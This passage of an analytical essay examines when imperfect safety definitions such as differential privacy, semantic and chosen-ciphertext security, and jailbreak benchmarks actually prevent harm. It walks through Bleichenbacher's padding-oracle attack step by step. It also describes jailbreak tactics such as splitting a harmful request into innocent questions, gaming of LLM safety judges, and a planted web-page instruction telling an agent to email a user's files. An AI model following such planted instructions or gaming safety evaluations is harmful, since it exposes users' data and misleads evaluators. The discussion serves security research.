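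Passing this test shows that a measure is consistent, but a consistent measure can still be invalid, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too low. A score can also change for a good reason that the tester overlooked. For instance, an adult's measured height may fall over the decades because people get shorter as they age.

### Measure the harm separately

The test closest to CAST is to improve the surrogate deliberately, keep everything else the same, and count how often the harm occurs. The hospital could add notes about 200 invented patients to its training data and its patient files, then train several versions of the chatbot. Testers who know only the patients' names and dates of birth would try to learn each diagnosis by any means they like. The results might look like this:

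| Training | Learned from the model's memory | Learned by opening a file | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without DP | 12 | 30 | 42 |
| ε = 8 | 2 | 30 | 32 |
| ε = 2 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| ε = 0.5 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

In this imaginary result, DP prevents real harm, but reducing ε below 2 prevents no additional harm. A team that kept publishing smaller values of ε would improve the surrogate without helping patients. The trial is also limited, because paid testers may not behave like real attackers.

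The separate measure must also be a good one. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with another poorly validated measure can create false confidence. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) reports a membership inference attack on synthetic health data made with DP. The attack largely failed on eight real people's records at ε = 10, and the paper concludes that this setting protects the data effectively against practical threats. But DP directly limits membership inference, so the attack's failure is weak evidence about other harms. The sample is also small. If an attack worked on a tenth of all records, a random sample of eight would include no vulnerable records 43% of the time. The records tested were easy to link to individuals, which makes them a harder test of the protection than a random sample, but eight is still very few.

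Other safety benchmarks are not always a reliable check either. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked models quite differently. They caution that these differences don't prove the benchmarks are badly made, since a concept such as bias has many sides and the benchmarks may measure different ones. Their most worrying example is BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than they matched rankings on other bias tests. A developer could therefore raise a model's BBQ accuracy by making it better at reasoning, without making it less biased. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

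Researchers have to decide which harms to count before they can count them. In the survey by Gajavalli and colleagues about education and hiring, students expected the use of demographic or personality data to lead to stereotyping, discrimination and manipulation, but were much less likely to see the data itself as private. A measure that counted only leaked secrets would miss those harms. The answers also depended on the setting. Students thought inferences about their creativity or motivation could lead to biased decisions in education, but not in hiring.

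The survey records which harms people fear, not how often those harms occur, so it cannot show whether DP reduces them. The hospital could start with a survey like this. If its patients mostly fear losing a job or being refused insurance, it could later ask them whether either had happened, and compare patients whose notes it used in training with similar patients whose notes it left out.

### Trace incidents back to the definition

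In the last test, an investigator asks of each recorded incident whether the system met the definition at the time, and whether meeting a stricter version would have prevented the harm. Suppose the hospital recorded twelve privacy incidents last year. In seven, staff posted a letter to the wrong address. In four, employees looked up people they knew, and in one, a stranger persuaded the chatbot to open a file. The model met its DP guarantee throughout, and no value of ε would have prevented any of the twelve.

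Apruzzese and colleagues ran this kind of test for adversarial examples by searching the AI Incident Database. Gajavalli and colleagues applied their categories of privacy harm to incidents from the same database. Researchers can more easily notice harms that no current definition covers if they sort incidents first by the harm people suffered and then by the technique involved.

Incident records miss some harms more often than others. A patient can easily tell that her letter went to the wrong house, but if a neighbour learned her diagnosis from the chatbot's memory, she might never find out how he knew. If the hospital's records show no leaks from the model's memory, DP could be working, or leaks could be going unreported. To find out which, the hospital would need to compare its records with those of similar hospitals that train without DP.

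### Harms too rare to count

CAST produced a clear answer from 1,498 patients because deaths were common, even among those on placebo. Most of the harms that safety definitions target are much rarer. Suppose that without DP, one patient in 10,000 has a diagnosis exposed each year, and that DP halves this rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need to follow about 470,000 patients in each group for a year. They could expect around 47 exposures without DP and 24 with it.

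An absence of recorded harm doesn't rule out a real risk. If a hospital treats 60,000 patients in a year and finds no leaked diagnoses, the true leak rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 20,000. This calculation assumes that the hospital would notice every leak.

Surrogates are hardest to check where people most want them. *Hard, harder, hardest* explains that medical researchers look for surrogates largely because trials are long and expensive, particularly when the outcome is rare. But a rare outcome also provides few cases for checking the surrogate, and a harm that has not happened yet, such as an epidemic that someone starts with a chatbot's help, provides none.

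To get more data, researchers could pool incident records from many hospitals, if the hospitals agreed on what to record. They could also count near misses, such as when the chatbot opened the wrong file but an alarm hid it in time. Near misses are more common than exposures, but they are themselves a surrogate, and reducing them might not reduce exposures. Experiments with invented patients provide plenty of data quickly, but only about attacks the testers think of.

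Medicine regulators can also approve a drug because it improves a surrogate, on condition that the company later tests whether patients benefit. Weir and Taylor recommend wider use of this approach. A health service could adopt DP on similar terms, by requiring hospitals to record how each leak of a diagnosis happened and setting a date to review the results.

Researchers can look for counterexamples, easier attacks and scores that change for no good reason even when there are no cases of the harm to study. These tests can show that a definition is bad, but a definition that passes all three may still do nothing to prevent the harm.

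## When does an imperfect definition earn its keep?

People who need protection now cannot wait for a perfect definition. Cryptographers have relied on imperfect definitions for four decades, and one guarded against a serious attack years before anyone discovered it.

### An attack that a definition anticipated

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. Cryptographers usually state Goldwasser and Micali's definition, *semantic security*, as a game. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length. A referee picks one at random, encrypts it and gives the result to the attacker, who guesses which message it was. The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power does noticeably better than a coin toss. A scheme that always encrypts a given message the same way fails, because the attacker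 can encrypt both messages and see which result matches.

This attacker never interacts with the person who decrypts. Shoup's *14 Years of Chosen Ciphertext Security* dates stronger definitions to 1990 and 1991. In the strongest, *chosen-ciphertext security*, the attacker may also submit any encrypted message except the target and see its decryption. Many people considered a weakness to such attackers purely theoretical, since no sensible web server decrypts messages for strangers.

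In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher found a practical attack of this kind on SSL 3.0, which then protected web traffic. A browser using SSL encrypted a random secret with the server's public key, and both sides derived their session keys from it. The encryption method, RSA, treats a message as a number m and computes c = m^e mod n, where e and n are public. The browser first padded the secret into a block that began with the bytes 0 and 2. If a block decrypted to something with the wrong format, the server replied with an error. The attack, which Bleichenbacher, in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS*, sets out in full, works roughly like this:

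1. Record an encrypted secret c from somebody else's connection.
2. Choose a number s and send the server c × s^e mod n, which decrypts to m × s mod n.
3. If the server accepts the format, the decrypted block begins with 0 and 2, so m × s mod n lies in a known narrow range. This rules out most values of m.
4. Choose a new s that will cut the remaining range roughly in half, and repeat until one value is left.

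With a 1,024-bit key, the attacker needs to send about a million messages. For each one, the server reveals only whether the decrypted text has the right format.

An encryption scheme with chosen-ciphertext security withstands this attack. In the formal game, the attacker receives whole decryptions and can check their format, so a server that reveals only whether the format is valid gives away less than the definition allows for. Nobody had to foresee padding errors for the definition to cover them. Cramer and Shoup had already published a practical scheme in May 1998 that provably met the definition under a standard assumption.

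The designers of TLS, SSL's successor, instead kept the old padding and told servers to react identically to good and bad blocks. Twenty years later, researchers found products from nine vendors that still revealed which blocks were bad, for example by dropping the connection or sending an alert twice. They demonstrated the flaw by signing a message with the private key behind facebook.com's certificate.

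Even under the stronger definition, the attacker learns only that a decryption failed, not why. A newer padding method, RSA-OAEP, has a proof of chosen-ciphertext security, yet Manger showed in 2001 that an attacker could recover a message if a server revealed at which stage decryption had failed. The attack takes slightly more than log₂ n queries, or about a thousand for a 1,024-bit key. On such a server, RSA-OAEP therefore took roughly a thousandth as many queries to attack as the method it replaced.

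### The long way to TLS 1.3

*Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) describes a similar history for the encryption TLS used after the two sides had agreed on a key. TLS 1.0 attached an authentication tag to each packet, padded it, and encrypted it in a mode called CBC. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved this combination secure and assured readers that current implementations were safe, but his model omitted the padding. Two years later, Brice Canvel and colleagues recovered text by finding out whether a server had rejected a packet for its padding or for its tag.

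TLS 1.1 made servers check the tag even when the padding was wrong, leaving only a small timing difference. In 2011 Kenneth Paterson and colleagues proved the new version secure, but warned that the proof might not apply if servers revealed why they had rejected a packet. In 2013 Paterson and Nadhem AlFardan used that timing difference to attack TLS 1.1.

TLS 1.3, published in 2018, dropped CBC and RSA key exchange. Dropping RSA key exchange should finally close off Bleichenbacher's attack, according to *Crypto Groundhog Day* (2022). TLS 1.3's designers invited researchers to analyse drafts before publication instead of waiting for attacks. In 2016 Cas Cremers and colleagues checked a draft with an automated proof tool. When they included a proposed feature for identifying users later in a session, the tool found a way to impersonate a user, and they reported it to the designers before the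 standard was final. An attempted proof is most useful at this stage, because changing a draft is far easier than updating every server on the internet.

### What the critics and defenders dispute

Koblitz and Menezes opened the dispute with an essay, *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), in which they argued that the theorem-proof style of pure mathematics often has limited relevance to cryptography and leads to confusing, misleading papers. They still want to keep proofs, which they credit in a later survey with making designers precise and ruling out whole classes of attack, so that testers can concentrate on the rest. But they would rather call a proof of security an "argument", because outsiders tend to accept a proof without question and expect an argument to have weak points.

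Their account of Bluetooth illustrates the danger. When two Bluetooth devices pair, each sends the other a point on a curve, with coordinates x and y, and they compute a shared key from the two points. Each device then displays a six-digit number derived from the x-coordinates, and the owner checks that the numbers match. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a "rigorous proof" that this method was secure. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann broke it by intercepting both points and changing each y-coordinate to zero. The six-digit numbers still matched, and a quarter of the time both devices ended up with a key of zero, which the attacker knew.

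In Lindell's proof, the six-digit number depended on the whole of each point, so the owner would have noticed the change. The proof therefore covered a slightly different protocol from the one people's headphones used. Checking the proof's logic would not have exposed this mismatch, and having a proof may have discouraged people from looking for it.

Koblitz and Menezes also think it is hopeless to define security against every physical leak, such as timing and power use. Some theorems assume that an attacker learns at most half the bits of a key, but nobody can guarantee that about a real device. Schemes built to satisfy such theorems are more complicated, which gives attackers more to exploit. Koblitz and Menezes recommend ad hoc countermeasures instead.

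Goldreich's *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) replied to the original essay after it appeared online. He argues that cryptography needs rigour more than other fields do, because an attacker acts after the designer has finished and looks for whatever the designer failed to imagine. Intuition about normal use is a poor guide to such attacks. When a provably secure scheme fails because its definition was weak, he blames the definition. He also says researchers should take contrived counterexamples seriously, since attacks that once looked contrived, including unrestricted chosen-ciphertext attacks, later harmed real systems.

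Goldreich is right about Bleichenbacher's attack, which designers who trusted their intuition had dismissed. But his reply is less persuasive about how people use proofs. The fault in TLS 1.0 lay in the model rather than the proof, but that distinction did not help users who had read that their software was safe.

Goldreich accepts that a useful idea can turn into a fetish. His example is the *random oracle model*, in which researchers write proofs as if a hash function, a program that scrambles data into a short string, gave perfectly random answers. They introduced the model as a sanity check, but many came to treat it as evidence of real security. Goldreich compares it to the bronze serpent in the Bible, which Moses made to heal snakebites and King Hezekiah destroyed centuries later because people were worshipping it. He would abolish the model and keep the rest of the theory. Koblitz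 and Menezes worry more about proofs that ignore the structure of the mathematical objects involved, as Lindell's did.

### One census form, one record

The US census suits differential privacy (DP) unusually well because each resident should have exactly one record. The dispute over using DP there is about how serious the privacy threat is and how much accuracy is lost by protecting against it.

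The Census Bureau must keep people's answers confidential, but it publishes population tables for areas as small as a city block. In 2010 it protected people mainly by swapping some households' records between areas. Its researchers later tried to undo this protection using published tables alone. Each table limits which combinations of residents are possible, and enough tables may leave only one combination. The researchers reconstructed a record for each of the 308.7 million residents, and 46% of these records were correct on block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. When they matched the records against commercial databases that contained names, they could confirm the identities of 52 million people, or 17% of the population.

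Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected in 2022 that the Bureau had no control group. They simulated random guesses about the residents of each block and found that most of the reported matches would be expected by chance. An outsider also could not check a match against the Bureau's confidential files, and neighbours already know much of the exposed information, such as a person's sex and approximate age.

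John Abowd and colleagues at the Bureau answered the first two objections in 2023. They showed that an outsider could verify, from published data alone, that every record was correct in 70% of blocks, which held 97 million people. In those blocks, an attacker could infer with 95% accuracy the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who differed from most of their neighbours. Guessing would be far less accurate. This is much better evidence of a real weakness than the original match rate, but it does not show that anyone has used the weakness to hurt a person.

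For the 2020 census, the Bureau added random noise under a DP guarantee but published each state's total population exactly. A trial release used a privacy budget of ε = 10.3 for data about people. Christopher Kenny and colleagues found that this release made it impossible to draw voting districts that met the usual legal standard for equal population, and that its errors depended on an area's racial and political make-up. With this data, they could also predict registered voters' race from their names and addresses as accurately as with the 2010 data. DP permits these predictions, just as it permits an insurer's inferences about smokers.

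After complaints about accuracy, the Bureau raised ε to 17.14 for the people in its redistricting data. The guarantee had allowed any probability to change by a factor of up to about 30,000, and it now allowed a factor of up to about 28 million. The theorem alone therefore guarantees very little, even with an excellent unit of privacy. The failure of Abowd and colleagues' reconstruction attack against the new system is better evidence of protection.

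Differential privacy was useful because it let the Census Bureau publish its method and its privacy-loss budget, so critics could argue about a specific number before the final release. The Bureau had kept the details of its 2010 swapping secret, so nobody outside could calculate how much it distorted the data.

### When the harm has no definition

Researchers on the security of language models have mostly given up precise surrogates of this kind. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that this has made a hard field even harder. An attack on an image classifier had to stay inside a norm ball and succeeded if the answer was wrong, while a *jailbreak*, a prompt meant to get around a chatbot's safeguards, can contain any text and succeeds if the answer is "harmful".

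Nobody has defined "harmful" exactly, so researchers often use another language model to judge a chatbot's answers. Many of these judges count any answer except a refusal as a successful attack, even when the answer is useless. A developer can also get an almost perfect score by filtering the chatbot's answers with a model that resembles the judge, because the filter and the judge will miss the same harmful answers. It is also unclear what counts as an attack, since someone who asks a chatbot to repeat a dangerous recipe they typed in themselves will get harmful text without learning anything new.

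The results are also hard to compare, because companies update their models without saying so. A defence that failed in March may appear to work in May because the company changed something else. Automated searches for attacks work poorly on text, so the best attacks have often come from people. The evidence Rando and colleagues cite for this dates from 2024, and better AI attackers may have since made it out of date. A defence may therefore resist today's attacks only because they are too weak.

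They recommend that each paper state whether its purpose is security or scientific understanding. A security paper can demonstrate a realistic attack without defining harm exactly, if the danger is clear. A scientific paper should study a formal problem small enough to measure, as work on norm balls did. Goodfellow had compared the norm ball to the fruit fly, which biologists study because it is convenient.

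Rando and colleagues also report four opposing views. Some researchers think the field looks less successful only because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. Others think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than misclassification, since a model should not explain how to build a bomb in any context. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split the request into innocent questions. A third group would combine several imperfect safeguards and keep their details private. Rando and colleagues reply that secrecy prevents outsiders from finding weaknesses before criminals do. A fourth group points out that newer models seem harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that average attacks may fail more often, but say the worst case has barely improved.

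Their proposal to label papers would take little effort and prevent much confusion. Their case for formal problems is weaker. They argue that researchers who cannot solve a carefully limited problem have little hope of solving the broader one, but that follows only if solving the broader problem requires solving the limited one. Suppose an AI agent reads a web page that contains a planted instruction to email the user's files to a stranger. Researchers may never find a model that reliably ignores such instructions, but a company could still prevent most of the harm by asking the user to approve every new recipient.

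### Definitions to discover or tools to replace

Some researchers hope for definitions that no attack can defeat. Wentworth (2022), in *Why Agent Foundations?*, calls these "True Names". He accepts that most measures fail when people optimise them hard, but argues that some don't have to.

His example is a device that leaks a radio signal. Its designers might require zero correlation between the signal and the device's secrets, but this is not enough. Suppose a secret number X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the signal is Y = X². The correlation is zero, because the positive and negative values cancel out. Yet whenever the signal is 0, a listener knows that X is 0. The designers should instead require zero *mutual information*, which is

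I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X) is the listener's uncertainty about X in bits before hearing the signal, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty afterwards. Here it falls from 1.58 bits to 0.67, so the signal reveals 0.92 bits. If the mutual information were zero, no listener could learn anything from the signal, however clever they were.

A commenter on the essay objected that nobody can confirm exactly zero mutual information from a finite number of measurements, and that physical objects always influence each other slightly. Wentworth answered that small errors do little damage if they are small everywhere. If a measure is always within d of the true value, the option that scores highest on it is at most 2d worse than the best option. He thinks measures fail when optimized because they are badly wrong in unfamiliar situations.

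This is a good general point, but it doesn't justify the definition in the radio example. A device could broadcast its entire 128-bit key once in every million uses and otherwise stay silent. The mutual information per use would be 128 divided by a million, or 0.000128 bits. An engineer might well accept such a small figure, although one use in a million exposes the whole key. Only the exact version of the definition, which requires zero mutual information, is safe, and engineers can only approximate it. Even the exact version would cover only the radio signal, not the device's power use.

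The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had a more modest view of definitions. He used the term *explication* for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* lists his four criteria for a good replacement, each a matter of degree:

- *Similarity:* people can use it in most cases where they used the old concept.
- *Exactness:* it has clear rules of use.
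- *Fruitfulness:* it helps people state general laws or prove theorems.
- *Simplicity:* it is no more complicated than the other three require.

On this view, several replacements can coexist for different purposes, and none is the correct one. Zoologists who stopped counting whales as fish had found a category that supported more general laws, but this did not show that everyone else had been wrong about the word.

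Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap answered that many problems stated in ordinary language come from its vagueness and disappear when people state them precisely. That answer may work for puzzles about truth or meaning, but it does not work for privacy, because a woman whose diagnosis has leaked still has her problem after somebody defines it more exactly.

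Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, argue that similarity and fruitfulness are in tension, because a new concept teaches people something by differing from the old one. In safety work, the people harmed may be those whose cases the two concepts treat differently, so similarity deserves more weight than Carnap gave it. His standard of fruitfulness also needs adjusting, because a definition that protects nobody can meet it, just as it can pass Rogaway's test. Dutilh Novaes and Reck suggest a broader reading, on which a fruitful concept should improve the situation of the people who use it.

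The history of encryption partly supports both sides. Chosen-ciphertext security comes close to what Wentworth hopes for, because it covered an attack that its designers had not imagined. But Manger's attack exploited a leak that the formal game could not represent, and a person had to decide what the game should include. For now, it seems safer to treat even the best definition as a tool and to record what it leaves out.

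### When a surrogate is worth optimising

An imperfect definition can still be useful when attackers cannot easily avoid the defense it describes. Someone who records traffic between a browser and a bank has little choice but to break the encryption, so stronger encryption hinders them. An attacker who can crop an image, however, has no reason to stay inside a norm ball, even where robustness within that ball is necessary for security.

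An imperfect definition is useful when somebody can check that the theorem's terms match the real system. A verified compiler has a published language standard to check against. The Census Bureau can look for duplicate forms, and a company that generates its own random passwords knows their min-entropy. Bluetooth failed this test because the protocol in the proof differed from the one in the standard.

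*Engineers keep useful safeguards that the proof does not require.* Krawczyk designed a faster version of a key-agreement protocol, partly by leaving out a check that his proof did not seem to need. The original designers had added the check to stop a known attack. According to Koblitz and Menezes, the proof had flaws, and some versions of the new protocol were open to that attack.

*People reconsider the definition when its use changes.* The standard definition of a secure digital signature dates from 1984 and requires that nobody can forge one. It does not stop someone from creating a new key that makes another person's existing signature appear to be their own. This hardly mattered when digital signatures replaced handwritten ones, but in an online lottery, a cheat could claim the winner's signed ticket. In 2015 researchers found the same weakness in a draft protocol for Let's Encrypt,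 a service that certifies websites' identities. The weakness would have let an attacker obtain a valid certificate for any site, and the designers fixed it before release.

An imperfect definition can be useful when someone can tell when to stop optimising for it. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* studies a measure that covers only some of the things people value. If resources are limited and people maximise the measure completely, everything it leaves out falls to its lowest possible level. People end up worse off than when they started if one of those things matters so much that no gain elsewhere could make up for losing it.

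Neth's numerical example can be adapted to the hospital chatbot. Let x be the chatbot's protection against leaks from the model's memory, and y the strength of its identity checks. The total benefit is x + y, and the budget requires 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The hospital starts with x = y = 3, a benefit of 6, and measures only x. At first it can spend unused money on x, which raises the benefit to 6.58. After that, it must cut y to raise x further. When y reaches zero, x and the total benefit are both 4.25.

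Neth's most practical remedy is to stop as soon as the overall result starts getting worse, then look for a better measure. This requires knowing only whether the result is improving, not by how much. The hospital could check this by repeating its trial with invented patients each time it lowers ε.
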